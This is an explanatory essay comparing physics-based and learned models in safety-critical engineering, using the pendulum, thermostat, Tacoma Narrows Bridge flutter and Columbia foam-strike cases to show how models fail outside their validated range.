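# Physics-based and learned models in safety-critical engineering

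## What a physics-based model assumes and what a learned model assumes

Safety-critical engineering deals with systems whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors, bridges, anti-lock brakes and ventilators. Nobody can test such a system in every condition it will meet, so engineers rely on models. A model here is any procedure that takes the conditions as input (a load, a speed, an outside temperature) and predicts how the system will behave. Engineers have traditionally built most of their models from physics. They now also use models that a computer has built from data, in fields such as driver assistance and medical imaging. The reasons for believing an untested prediction differ between the two kinds of model.

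A physics-based model combines stated physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, with stated simplifications, such as ignoring air resistance. A fitted formula is an equation whose form or constants someone chose to match test data. A learned model also gets its content from data, but on a much larger scale. It is usually a neural network, a program with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs match recorded examples. Many learned models are black boxes, meaning that users can see the outputs but can't get a usable explanation from the model's internal workings.

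Every model has a validated range, the conditions under which someone has checked its predictions against measurement. Using it outside that range is extrapolation.

The difference between physics-based and learned models is a matter of degree. Nearly every physics-based model contains measured constants, and some contain whole fitted formulas. Learned models can also have physics built into them. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe networks whose designers impose conservation laws, and methods that search a data set for the shortest equation that describes it. It is usually more helpful to ask which parts of a model came from a law and which from data than to classify the whole model as one type or the other.

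### A pendulum

Take a small weight swinging on a light rod. At an angle θ from the vertical, the part of gravity that pulls the weight back towards the middle is proportional to sin θ. Newton's second law then gives the angular acceleration as −(g/L) sin θ, where L is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s² on Earth. For small swings sin θ is almost equal to θ itself (in radians). Put θ in place of sin θ and the equation has a simple solution, a steady oscillation whose period is

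T = 2π√(L/g)

Suppose someone who has never seen this law times two pendulums. The 0.5 m pendulum takes 1.42 s per swing and the 1.5 m pendulum takes 2.46 s. They draw a straight line through the two points, T = 0.90 + 1.04L, and use it for pendulums of every other length.

| Pendulum | Straight line | Law | Error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.42 s | 1.42 s | none |
| 1 m | 1.94 s | 2.01 s | −3% |
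| 1.5 m | 2.46 s | 2.46 s | none |
| 2.5 m | 3.50 s | 3.17 s | +10% |
| 10 m | 11.3 s | 6.3 s | +78% |
| 1 m, on the Moon | 1.94 s | 4.94 s | −61% |

The line works well enough between the two measurements, but it is useless at 10 m, and a check at 1 m would not have revealed that. In the last row it fails for a different reason. The line has no term for gravity because gravity did not vary during the measurements, and no amount of further timing in the same room would have revealed the omission.

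The error comes from assuming a straight line, not from fitting itself. If the same person had fitted a power law, T = aLᵇ, to the same two measurements, they would have found b = 0.50 and predicted the period at 10 m to within a few hundredths of a second. Learned models also contain assumptions of this kind, called inductive bias, which is what a learning method tends to assume when the data leave several answers open. The assumption is easy to see with a straight line, but in a neural network it is spread over the architecture and the training procedure, and usually nobody has written it down. A well-chosen bias can still help a lot. For example, Vinuesa and colleagues sketch a method in which a network compresses a video of a swinging pendulum into two numbers, the angle and its rate of change, and a second procedure then looks for a short equation connecting them.

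The law also fails at large angles, because its derivation replaces sin θ with θ. At 90 degrees sin θ is 1 while θ is 1.57, so the simplified equation overstates the restoring pull by more than half. A real 1 m pendulum released from there has a period of 2.37 s, 18% longer than the formula gives. At 20 degrees the discrepancy is under 1%. An engineer can calculate where the law fails and by how much without running a test, by going back to the equation before the simplification.

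This only works for simplifications that someone noticed making. The derivation also assumes that the pivot is fixed and that there is no air. An engineer who has never considered that the pivot might move will not check for the effect, and if it does move, the formula will give wrong answers with no sign of the error.

*AI + Safety* (Agrell, Hafver and colleagues, 2018), a position paper from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, illustrates the gravity problem with a synthetic golf tournament of about 8,500 shots, excluding putts. A model trained on such records would be good at recommending a club for a given distance on Earth, but its advice would be backwards on the Moon. On Earth, the steeply lofted pitching wedge gives the shortest shot, partly because backspin and air slow the ball. On the Moon, where there is next to no air, the differences in distance come almost entirely from launch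 angle, and the pitching wedge hits farthest. The equations of flight account for this, but they don't include how much players' strikes vary from shot to shot, which matters a great deal to a golfer and can only be learned from the records. The paper concludes that safety-critical systems need data to capture variation and physics to extrapolate.

### A thermostat

In the pendulum example, the line gave wrong predictions because it extended beyond the range of the data. A model can also give wrong answers inside that range if someone uses it for a different type of question.

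A house loses 200 W of heat for every kelvin of difference between inside and outside, and a thermostat holds the inside at 20 °C. The heater runs at 2,000 W when it is 10 °C outside, 4,000 W at 0 °C, and 6,000 W at −10 °C. Regression is a standard procedure for estimating how one recorded quantity changes with another. If it is used on a winter of logs from this house to estimate the effect of heating on indoor temperature, the result is zero, because the indoor temperature stayed constant while the heating varied by a factor of three.

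The regression correctly forecasts that the house will be at 20 °C tomorrow, but it is badly wrong about what happens when someone disconnects the thermostat and changes the heating. If they run the heater 1,000 W above its previous level, the house warms by 1,000/200 = 5 K, at which point the extra heat loss equals the extra heat. If they switch the heater off when it is 0 °C outside, the house eventually cools to 0 °C. The regression predicts 20 °C in both cases. Ten more winters of logs would not fix this, and neither would adding the outdoor temperature to the regression, because the outdoor temperature exactly determines the heating while the thermostat is connected.

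Setting the heater by hand is an intervention, which is a change imposed on one variable from outside while the rest of the mechanism is left alone. A causal model predicts the results of interventions as well as what tends to occur together. The heat balance of the house, heating power = 200 × (inside temperature − outside temperature), serves as a causal model if the engineer also knows which variables affect which, because the equation doesn't specify this.

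Causal models and physics-based models overlap, but they are not the same. A drug trial that randomly assigns patients to treatment supports a causal claim without using any physics. Learned models can also capture causal relationships, for example when their data include a deliberate change. Suppose the owner lowers the thermostat from 20 °C to 16 °C on a night when it is 0 °C outside. Once the indoor temperature settles, the heater draws 3,200 W instead of 4,000 W. Dividing the 800 W difference by the 4 K change recovers the figure of 200 W per kelvin.

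Agrell and colleagues explain the distinction using three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the house, a question of association is which indoor temperatures occur with which levels of heating. A question of intervention is what will happen if the owner adds 1 kW of heating. A counterfactual question is about something that did not happen, such as whether the pipes would have frozen last night if the heater had failed. Logs of normal operation are enough to answer only questions of association.

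Large industrial plants have the same problem, because controllers run them all the time. In the preprint *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), the independent researcher Ghosh argues that a model trained purely on passive records of a controlled system reproduces the correlations that the existing controller created, and will generally mispredict the effects of actions the controller never took. His main example is data-centre cooling. Experiments could help, but Ghosh points out that a prudent operator refuses to try the most informative conditions, such as faults and excursions past a limit. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, also notes that methods for learning causally sound relationships exist, but often need controlled interventions that are hard to carry out on a safety-critical system.

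### Tests, mechanisms and margins

Confidence in a prediction can rest on tests, a mechanism or a margin of safety. Most designs use all three, but each supports different claims when the system operates outside the tested conditions.

Tests require no understanding of how a system works. If n independent trials pass without a failure, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, whether the system is a steel cable or a neural network. Tests can also expose mechanisms that no designer thought of. The inference holds only if future use resembles the trials, and applying a test result to other conditions requires a further assumption. For learned components, the National Academies identify this assumption as a form of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get a response between theirs. This assumption covers only interpolation, so it does not justify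 a prediction at 10 m from measurements at 0.5 m and 1.5 m.

A physics-based model can extrapolate as far as its laws apply and its simplifications hold, but it cannot account for a process it leaves out. It also helps only if somebody does the calculation, as Mercedes-Benz found in 1997 when a Swedish magazine tipped over its new A-class in an evasive manoeuvre at fairly low speed. If the car were a rigid block in a turn of radius r, with its centre of mass at height h and its wheels a distance b to either side, it would start to tip when the overturning effect of the turn, (mv²/r) × h, exceeded the steadying effect of its weight, mg × b. The limiting speed is therefore √(grb/h). Agrell and colleagues acknowledge that a real car is more complicated, but think such a check should have been fairly simple to do before anyone built the car. Mercedes-Benz recalled the cars it had sold, suspended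 sales for three months and redesigned the chassis and suspension.

A margin of safety is spare capacity, such as a cable that breaks only at several times its working load. It makes errors up to a certain size harmless without making the prediction more accurate. Its advantage over the other two grounds is that it covers even errors whose cause nobody understands. But somebody has to choose its size. A margin of 10% on the period would cover the straight line up to a length of about 2.5 m, and the pendulum law up to a swing of just under 70 degrees. Both limits come from the full equation of motion. Someone with only the two measurements could not have worked them out, or known that the margin was far too small at 10 m. A margin against one kind of failure may also give no protection against another, as when an oversized heater protects the house from cold but not from fire.

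A system can also adjust its margins during operation. The National Academies say that an automated car that meets an unfamiliar object should slow down and leave more space. To do this, the car's software must recognize that the object is unfamiliar, which existing learning methods do not do well.

Ghosh would let a model control a critical system only if, for every action it proposes, it either predicts the consequence within a certified tolerance or flags that it cannot. He prefers a model with a modest range and a reliable boundary to a more accurate one with no boundary. The straight line fails this test. So does the pendulum formula alone, since it gives 2.01 s for both a 5-degree swing and a 90-degree one. Any warning about the larger swing comes from an engineer who remembers the derivation or from an error bound attached to the model. Ghosh defends the older engineering methods because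 their developers did work out such bounds, although he grants that constants in those methods had to be calibrated separately for each installation and that the guarantees reached only seconds ahead.

### Many models, one test score

The straight line and the power law both fit the two pendulum measurements exactly, but their predictions at 10 m differ by 5 seconds. Infinitely many other curves pass through the same two points. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described this problem in present-day learned models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first posted in November 2020).

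A pipeline is the full procedure a developer follows to train and validate a predictor. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors that score equally well on the test. The test usually uses held-out data, which are examples the developer set aside before training, drawn from the same source as the training examples. Testing on these examples can show that a predictor has not merely memorised its training set, but it cannot distinguish between two predictors that agree on data from that source and differ elsewhere. Developers often treat such predictors as interchangeable because their scores match. D'Amour and colleagues presented evidence that this has practical consequences in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and medical genomics.

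This difficulty is separate from bad data. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a plain-language account of the work, acknowledges familiar causes of failure, such as poorly curated data or a training task that does not match the real one. Even when developers have dealt with those, a model's behaviour in use can vary between training runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that starts off the random choices made during training. This is similar to a bridge formula whose predictions beyond the tested spans depend on a dice roll, which no engineer would accept. The test score will not reveal the variation.

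*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines medical imaging models, whose test scores vary when only the random seed changes. If two runs of the same model can differ by a statistically significant amount, a significant difference between two different models is weaker evidence that one is better. In the paper's simulations, which it calls preliminary, claims of superiority need more evidence once this variation is included. Averaging over many seeds makes the comparison more stable, but a hospital installs a single trained model, whose performance may differ from the average.

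Developers can narrow down what a learned model relies on by adding tests for specific suspicions. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. On photographs where the bears always stand in snow, it would score the same as a system that relied on the animal's shape. Changing the backgrounds separates the two, but somebody has to suspect the snow first. Physics-based models with many adjustable constants have the same weakness, since different settings can often match the same measurements. However, the modeller can at least list the constants and vary them one at a time.

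### Two engineering traditions

The central finding of the National Academies committee, chaired by the engineer George Pappas, was a gap between safety engineers and machine-learning researchers, who have different methods, standards and cultures and rarely talk to each other. The committee's report covers knowledge and practice up to the end of 2024 and concentrates on systems such as vehicles, medical robots and power grids.

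Much of the difference lies in the specification, a precise statement of what a component must do, against which engineers can test it or prove it correct. In traditional design, every component has a written specification. For a learned component, the National Academies observe, the set of training examples takes its place. Such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. The range it covers is also hard to state. The straight line has a validated range of 0.5 m to 1.5 m, but for camera images the range is defined only implicitly, by whatever the examples span, because every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel and developers frequently reuse data collected for another purpose.

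The communities also differ over what counts as a good result. The committee compares the best accuracy it cites on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, with a common requirement for safety-critical systems. The ImageNet result is 97.0% correct, so its error rate is 3%, or 30 million times the required 10⁻⁹. This comparison is rough, because a benchmark measures errors per picture while safety standards often measure dangerous failures per hour of operation, and a car's software processes many successive pictures of the same pedestrian. A more careful calculation would change the factor but not remove the gap, which Pappas gives as the reason machine learning cannot yet perform at the level that safety-critical use demands.

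The committee still sees a place for learned components in such systems and credits them with abilities that earlier methods lacked. In drone racing, for example, a learned controller improved on previous control methods and beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions won easily after a small change to the track. The committee proposes accepting that the learned component will make errors and designing the surrounding system accordingly, with radar and laser sensors to back up the camera and components that measure their own uncertainty so that the system can act cautiously when uncertainty is high.

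The committee acknowledges a difficulty with this plan. The component that detects unfamiliar conditions is often learned too, so it works only if the training data varied in all the important ways that new situations will, and nobody can check that before deployment. Formal proof methods can so far certify a network only against narrow classes of change, such as small alterations to an image's pixels, and they do not scale to large networks, so verification still relies on testing.

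Safety engineering also relies on an assumption that cannot be verified. According to the committee, hazard analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system and its constraints. An engineer can get close to that for a weight on a rod, but it is much harder to be sure that the list of mechanisms is complete for a large structure in moving air, however carefully engineers have written it.

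## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge: a physical model with a mechanism missing

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened on 1 July 1940 and fell on 7 November in a wind of about 42 mph (19 m/s). Its designers had allowed for winds of 120 mph, according to a 2018 article in STRUCTURE magazine. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so the steady push on the bridge that morning was only about an eighth of what it was designed to carry. The designers had calculated this steady load but left out another effect of wind.

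### The design

A suspension bridge's deck hangs from cables, which heavy vehicles pull out of shape as they cross. Designers therefore stiffen the deck with trusses or girders along its edges to spread the load. American designers of the 1930s calculated how much stiffening a bridge needed using deflection theory, a method from the Austrian engineer Josef Melan that treats the cables and deck as resisting the load together. The dead weight of a long span pulls its cables so tight that traffic hardly disturbs them, so a longer and heavier bridge needs less stiffening. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) recounts that designers used this result to make decks shallower, and that the George Washington Bridge of 1931 had almost no deck trussing.

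The state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, planned an $11 million Tacoma bridge with trusses 25 feet (7.6 m) deep. By most accounts the federal agency financing the project wanted something cheaper, and the state hired Leon Moisseiff, a New York consultant who had translated Melan's work. Moisseiff's bridge had a main span of 2,800 feet (853 m), but its cables were only 39 feet (12 m) apart and it was stiffened by solid steel girders 8 feet (2.4 m) deep. The span was 72 times the width and 350 times the girder depth. American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down* gives an older rule of thumb limiting the span to 150 times the depth. Trusses 25 feet deep would have met it, with a ratio of 112.

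Moisseiff and his colleague Frederick Lienhard treated the wind as a steady load. According to a 2016 account published by the American Physical Society, they argued that the wind would push the deck only sideways, and that the cables were stiff enough to resist it. Three engineers who reviewed the design for the state agreed. They wrote that the only limit on narrowness was how far the deck could move sideways without alarming drivers, and that even a longer span of the same width would do no harm. They had no time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses, and wrote that they had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". Another reviewer, T. L. Condon, recommended considering a wider bridge, though he said he was not qualified to check the calculations for such a long span.

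Engineers already had evidence of the missing effect. Wind had destroyed earlier, lighter suspension bridges, including the Wheeling Bridge in 1854, and the literature described these failures. Aircraft engineers also knew of flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the passing air. *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (Scanlan, 2002) dates firm theories of flutter in thin wings to the mid and late 1930s. The federal investigators concluded in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941) that nobody had realised that forces known to wreck small bridges could affect one this large. Griggs (2022) reprints their conclusions in the second part of his history.

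The deck began to bounce in the wind during construction, and motorists came to enjoy the ride. Eldridge told a newspaper that the bouncing was harmless because it was only 4 feet, while temperature changes could make the centre span rise and fall by 10 feet or more. The comparison is valid for slow movement that stops when the temperature stops changing, but not for an oscillation that gains energy with every cycle.

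### How the twisting fed itself

Early on 7 November the deck was rising and falling 38 times a minute, by about 3 feet from crest to trough, but stayed level from side to side. Around 10 a.m. it suddenly began to twist instead, 12 times a minute, with the two halves of the span tilting in opposite directions. The roadway tilted as far as 45 degrees each way. About an hour later most of the main span fell into the water.

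In *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, the physicists Green and Unruh describe the engineer Allan Larsen's model of how a steady wind could drive this motion. In cross-section, the deck and its solid girders formed a squat H. As the deck passes through level with its windward edge rising, air breaks away from the top of the windward girder and rolls up into a vortex just behind it, above the roadway. The low pressure inside the vortex pulls the windward edge upwards, the way it is already moving. The vortex then drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind speed. Once it is past the middle, it lifts the leeward half, twisting the deck the other way.

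Whether the vortex adds energy to the twisting or removes it depends on how long it takes to cross the deck. If it takes exactly one period of the oscillation, it adds as much energy as it removes. In a faster wind it adds more than it removes, while in a slightly slower wind it removes more and the twisting dies away. A vortex that crosses in half a period lifts first the windward edge and then the leeward edge, each time as that edge rises. As it leaves, a new vortex forms on the underside and pulls each edge down in turn as that edge falls.

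In the model, the critical wind speed is 3.6 to 4 times the deck width divided by the period. For a 12 m deck twisting once every 5 seconds, this is about 9 m/s, or 20 mph, roughly half the wind speed that morning. Green and Unruh found that Larsen's version predicts the critical speed well but is inaccurate in stronger winds, where a broad region of low pressure behind the girder adds to the effect of the vortex. Film of the collapse broadly supports the model. Dust from the crumbling roadway shows a large vortex moving across the deck and passing the middle in less than one period.

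Engineers can describe the result without following each vortex. Scanlan writes the wind's effect as an extra term in the equation of motion. If the deck only twists, the equation for each metre of its length is

I(α″ + 2ζωα′ + ω²α) = ½ρU²B² [K A₂ (Bα′/U) + K² A₃ α]

Here α is the angle of twist, α′ its rate of change and α″ its acceleration. I is the deck's moment of inertia per metre, ω its natural frequency in radians per second, and ζ its damping, expressed as a fraction of the amount that would prevent oscillation. On the right, ρ is the density of air, U the wind speed, B the deck width and K the ratio Bω/U. A₂ and A₃ are dimensionless coefficients that depend on the shape of the deck and on K.

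The left side is the small-swing pendulum equation with friction added, and a designer who considers only a steady sideways wind has zero on the right. The A₃ term acts like a slight change in stiffness, while the A₂ term is proportional to the speed of twisting, as friction is. Moving it to the left and substituting for K gives a net damping of

2Iζω − ½ρB⁴ωA₂

For a deck like Tacoma's, A₂ is negative in light winds, so the air adds to the friction. A₂ becomes positive as the wind rises, and once it exceeds 4Iζ/(ρB⁴) the net damping is negative. Every small twist then grows, and a course note from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that the peaks increase exponentially until other effects slow the growth. If the net damping were minus 1%, each swing would be about 6% larger than the last, and the twist would grow tenfold in about three minutes.

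The investigators had direct evidence for this from Dunn, a Caltech professor who tested a section model of the deck in a wind tunnel for the 1941 report. In his measurements, the damping changed from positive to negative at a critical wind speed.

### Why it was not resonance

Many physics textbooks have presented the collapse as an example of resonance, the large response of a system to a periodic push at its natural frequency. The engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan objected to this in the *American Journal of Physics* in 1991. In a passage reproduced on *Mark Ketchum's Bridge Aerodynamics Page*, they call forced resonance and self-excitation "fundamentally different phenomena".

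Resonance requires a force that varies at its own frequency, and a steady wind doesn't vary. The usual explanation is that the force came from vortices, which a blunt object sheds at regular intervals even when it is still. Green and Unruh note that at 42 mph the deck would have shed these vortices about once a second, five times as often as it twisted. In Larsen's model, the deck's motion creates the vortices, so their frequency always matches the twisting.

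The two explanations also lead to different predictions. A resonant response peaks at one wind speed and falls off on either side, whereas flutter starts at a threshold and continues above it. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse*, an article from the American Institute of Physics, cites a 2003 analysis by Bernard Feldman that found no resonance peak for the twisting motion. A designer can prevent resonance at a given wind speed by shifting the bridge's natural frequency, but to prevent flutter, the designer has to raise the threshold above any wind speed the bridge will meet.

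### What started the twisting

The bridge bounced for four months, and for several hours that morning in winds near 40 mph, without twisting. This is strange if a 20 mph wind was enough for flutter. Negative damping explains why the twisting grew but not why it began when it did. The federal investigators thought that a band had slipped on the north cable at mid-span, where ties held the deck to the cable, and that this slip probably started the twisting.

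Others have looked for the answer in the structure itself. The mathematician Joseph McKenna proposed that the vertical cables holding the deck went slack, so the bridge could jump from a small oscillation to a large one. Green and Unruh reply that the cables were not slack, according to Frederick Farquharson, a University of Washington engineer who went out onto the twisting deck. They also object that McKenna assumes a periodic driving force without saying where it came from.

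Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, reject the purely aerodynamic explanations. They simulated the bridge without wind or damping and found that its up-and-down motion becomes unstable above a certain size and passes energy into twisting. This would explain why the bridge started twisting so suddenly. For the pattern of nine waves, close to what witnesses saw, the threshold is 3.8 m from crest to trough. Arioli and Gazzola say this agrees with the motion on the day, but Farquharson recorded 3 feet, about a quarter of that threshold. They also leave to later work how the wind affects the bridge once it starts twisting, so even if they are right about the trigger, flutter could still have made the twisting grow.

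The 2008 paper *A theoretical approach to the interaction between buckling and resonance instabilities* suggests that buckling and gusts acted together, but leaves the comparison with real cases to future research.

### Measuring the missing term

The replacement bridge of 1950 has open trusses 33 feet deep, and grates in the roadway let air through. Griggs remarks that, apart from the grates, it resembles the suspension bridges built before deflection theory. This design gives up the savings Moisseiff was after. To build long, light spans safely, engineers needed to predict flutter.

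In 1948 Friedrich Bleich made the first attempt at a theory by applying the equations for a thin aircraft wing to the bridge. The physics was wrong because air follows the surface of a wing smoothly but breaks away from the edges of a blunt deck. Nobody could calculate the resulting forces from first principles, and in 1971 Scanlan and his student Tomko published a way to measure them instead.

Scanlan explains the method in *Modern Approaches to Solution of the Wind Problems of Long Span Bridges* (1976). Engineers mount a short section of model deck on springs in a wind tunnel, set it moving and record how the oscillation changes. The rate of decay in still air gives the friction of the apparatus. When the wind is on, the change in that rate gives A₂ and the change in frequency gives A₃. Repeating the test at different wind speeds produces a curve for each coefficient. Engineers call these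 coefficients flutter derivatives, and the full set for lift, drag and twist has 18.

The model must match the bridge's shape but not its weight or stiffness, because those enter the equation separately. An engineer can therefore combine the measured curves with the mass and stiffness of a planned bridge, add up the forces along the span, and solve for the wind speed at which the damping reaches zero. For Japan's Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge, which in 2002 had the longest suspended span in the world, Scanlan cites predictions well within 10% of the response of a 1:100 model of the full span. The method also works for existing bridges. Scanlan considered the Golden Gate Bridge only marginally stable in a cross wind, even with bracing added around 1955, and in the early 1990s he and a colleague showed that fairings on its deck and railings could substantially raise its flutter speed.

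Flutter derivatives are fitted numbers inside a mechanistic equation. The equation sets how they combine with the deck's mass, width and stiffness, but their values have to be measured in tests for each new deck shape. Using them on a full-size bridge also assumes that air flows past the model as it would past the real deck. The Reynolds number, which compares the air's inertia with its viscosity, can be several orders of magnitude too low in a small model. Engineers usually argue that sharp edges make the air break away at the same places at any scale. Scanlan calls this assumption mostly unverified, and the Akashi-Kaikyo comparison doesn't test it because the results were compared with those from another model. But he reports that no comparable collapse had occurred since 1940.

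### Looking for an omission

Engineers could not tell from deflection theory that a mechanism was missing. The cruder rule of thumb would have excluded the 8-foot girders, but it came with no explanation, so engineers could not tell when it was safe to break. The George Washington Bridge stood even though its design broke the rule.

A learned model trained on the bridges standing in 1938 would have had the same gap, since none of them was as slender as Tacoma. Retraining it with the collapse added to the data would not have shown whether the width, the weight or the solid girders caused the failure, because the collapse was only one example. Engineers with an equation of motion knew that the missing mechanism had to act as a force or a turning moment on the deck. They could move a scale model of the deck in a wind tunnel, measure that moment, and change one feature of the shape at a time.

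Engineers still had to decide to investigate, and to study the right motion. Before the collapse, Farquharson was testing a 54-foot model of the bridge, but he was trying to stop the bouncing. He recommended rounded fairings along the girders, and the bridge authority had ordered the steel for them when the deck fell. The federal investigators later found some evidence that the fairings would have made the bridge less stable in twisting.

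## The Columbia foam strike: a fitted formula used outside its data

When foam hit the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, engineers had an equation for the damage, whereas the designers of the Tacoma bridge had none for the effect that destroyed it. But the Columbia equation was fitted to test data, and the foam was hundreds of times larger than any piece in that data.

Columbia took off on 16 January. About 82 seconds later, a block of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and spent a week assessing it. On 1 February, as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot air flowed into the wing through a hole and melted the aluminium structure. The shuttle broke up and its seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the hole to the foam and reconstructs the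 engineers' assessment.

Brittle tiles protected the underside of the wing from heat, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite, protected its leading edge. The foam struck with about 15,000 foot-pounds of energy, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the original specification required these materials to survive only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, because designers assumed only tiny debris would hit them.

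### The Crater equation

On 18 January, analysts at Boeing estimated that the block measured up to 20 by 16 by 6 inches (51 by 41 by 15 cm) and had hit at about 750 ft/s (229 m/s), at an angle of less than 20 degrees. These estimates later proved accurate. To predict how deeply the foam would have dug into the tiles, the analysts used a formula called Crater:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

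Here p is the depth of the damage. L, d and ρ_P are the foam's length, diameter and density. V is the component of its velocity perpendicular to the tile's surface, and V* is the speed it needs to break through the tile's coating. S_T is the tile's compressive strength and ρ_T its density. The constant 0.0195 is empirical.

The formula goes back to 1966, when Allen Richardson and A. H. McHugh of North American Aviation used regression to derive an equation for micrometeoroids hitting metal. Engineers adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. They normally used it on launch day to judge whether ice falling from the tank could cause damage. They had never before used it during a flight.

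*Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), the engineers' slides of 23 January, lists a predicted depth of 4.7 inches for a strike at 720 ft/s and 13 degrees. The velocity perpendicular to the tile is 720 × sin 13° ft/s, or 1,944 inches per second. The equation gives the same depth with this velocity, L = 20 in, d = 6 in, a foam density of 0.0014 lb/in³, a tile strength of 53 psi, a tile density of 0.0052 lb/in³ and V* set to zero.

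The Board compared these inputs with the conditions under which engineers had tested or validated the formula:

| Quantity | Tested or validated | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 in³ | 1,200 in³ |
| Largest block | 3 × 1 × 1 in | 20 × 10 × 6 in |
| Diameter, d | 0.4–2 in | 6 in |
| L/d | 1–20 | 3.3 |
| Foam density | 1–3 lb/ft³ | 2.4 lb/ft³ |
| Speed | up to 810 ft/s | about 700 ft/s |

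A volume of 1,200 cubic inches is 400 times that of the largest piece tested, and the engineers' larger estimate of 1,920 cubic inches is 640 times. The tests had also used single tiles, while a block this size would hit several at once. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed they could hit the shuttle.

The foam's shape, density and speed were within the limits, but its size was not. If the other inputs and L/d stay fixed, p is proportional to d. A piece 2 inches across, at the edge of the validated range, gives a depth of 1.6 inches, and a 6-inch piece gives 4.7 inches. This scaling would make sense if the tile's coating and thickness grew with the foam, but they stay the same. The formula does not include tile thickness, so it could return a depth of 4.7 inches for a tile no more than 2.8 inches thick. Nothing in its output shows that the 6-inch calculation is an extrapolation.

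### Why the team discounted the prediction

Parker and colleagues listed five places where the lightest type of tile, between 1.7 and 2.8 inches thick, covered the wing. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile at all five. Taken literally, these predictions meant the foam had exposed the aluminium underneath, which could burn through during re-entry.

In the tests with small pieces of foam, Crater had predicted more damage than the foam caused, so engineers called it conservative. The team inferred that the strike on Columbia would also do less damage than Crater predicted.

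The tests supported this only for pieces up to 3 cubic inches. A formula's error comes from whatever it omits or misstates, and that error can change with size as much as the damage can. If the prediction is unreliable at 1,200 cubic inches, a correction learned at 3 cubic inches is unreliable there too. The error can even change direction. For example, the straight line fitted to two pendulums gives a period slightly too short at 1 m and far too long at 10 m.

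Judging by the engineers' own figures, Crater would probably overpredict damage less for larger pieces of foam. In the tests, small pieces had often failed to break the tile's coating at speeds where Crater predicted damage. The depths on the main slide fit the equation only if V*, the speed needed to break the coating, is about zero. But that speed fell as the pieces got bigger, from 542 ft/s at 0.11 cubic inches to 208 ft/s at 3 cubic inches. Parker and colleagues extended this trend to 1,920 cubic inches and got 33 ft/s. For a strike at 720 ft/s and 10 degrees, the equation with that threshold still gave a depth of 3.4 inches, more than the thickness of any tile on their list.

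They also looked at an earlier flight, STS-50, which had landed with a gouge half an inch deep after losing a similar piece of foam. With the 33 ft/s threshold, Crater predicted a depth of 0.53 inches, which is barely an overprediction. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the strike angle was an estimate and another 2 degrees would have tripled the predicted depth.

The team also discounted the result because the bottom layer of each tile is denser and much stronger than the rest, which Crater ignores. This is a sound physical reason to expect less penetration than Crater predicted. But Parker and colleagues presented no calculation of how much foam the layer could stop. They stated that the layer would survive even in the worst case, and their heat calculations then assumed that 0.2 to 0.4 inches of tile remained.

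A conservative formula protects people only if they act when it predicts danger. Once the team attributed Crater's prediction of deep damage to the formula's conservatism, no prediction from Crater could alert them to a real danger.

### Calculating the damage to tiles from physics

Even so, the team's conclusion about the tiles was probably right. The evidence is in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), an appendix by James Walker of the Southwest Research Institute. The institute began by crushing small cubes of foam and tile. The foam gave way at 220 kPa (32 psi) and the tile at 345 kPa (50 psi).

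When foam hits a tile, the foam therefore starts to collapse first. The pressure continues to rise with the speed of impact, and the tile crushes once the pressure reaches 345 kPa. Conservation of mass and momentum gives the speed at which this happens:

V_crush = u_T + u_F + (S_T − S_F) / [ρ(c + u_F)]

S_T and S_F are the crushing pressures of the tile and the foam. By the time each material reaches its crushing pressure, the compression waves have set the tile moving at u_T = 5.0 m/s and the foam at u_F = 12.5 m/s. The foam's density at that point is ρ = 39.5 kg/m³, and further compression travels through the collapsing foam at c = 49.8 m/s. The result is 68 m/s, or 224 ft/s.

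Only the velocity at right angles to the surface counts towards this threshold, so foam moving at 720 ft/s must hit at 18 degrees or more to crush a tile. Parker and colleagues had considered angles of 6 to 13 degrees for the tiles. Investigators later fired five full-size blocks at a tiled landing-gear door, at 5 to 13 degrees and more than 700 ft/s. The worst damage was small gouges that started at tile edges.

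The equation does not include the size of the foam, which suggests that it was a mistake to extend the falling trend in V* down to 33 ft/s. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's appendix, the narrowest test pieces probably buckled before they could press on the tile with full force. Wider pieces do not buckle this way, so the threshold should level off, and the 208 ft/s measured at 3 cubic inches is already close to the calculated value. Crater did continue to overpredict at large sizes, but the tests on small pieces could not have established that.

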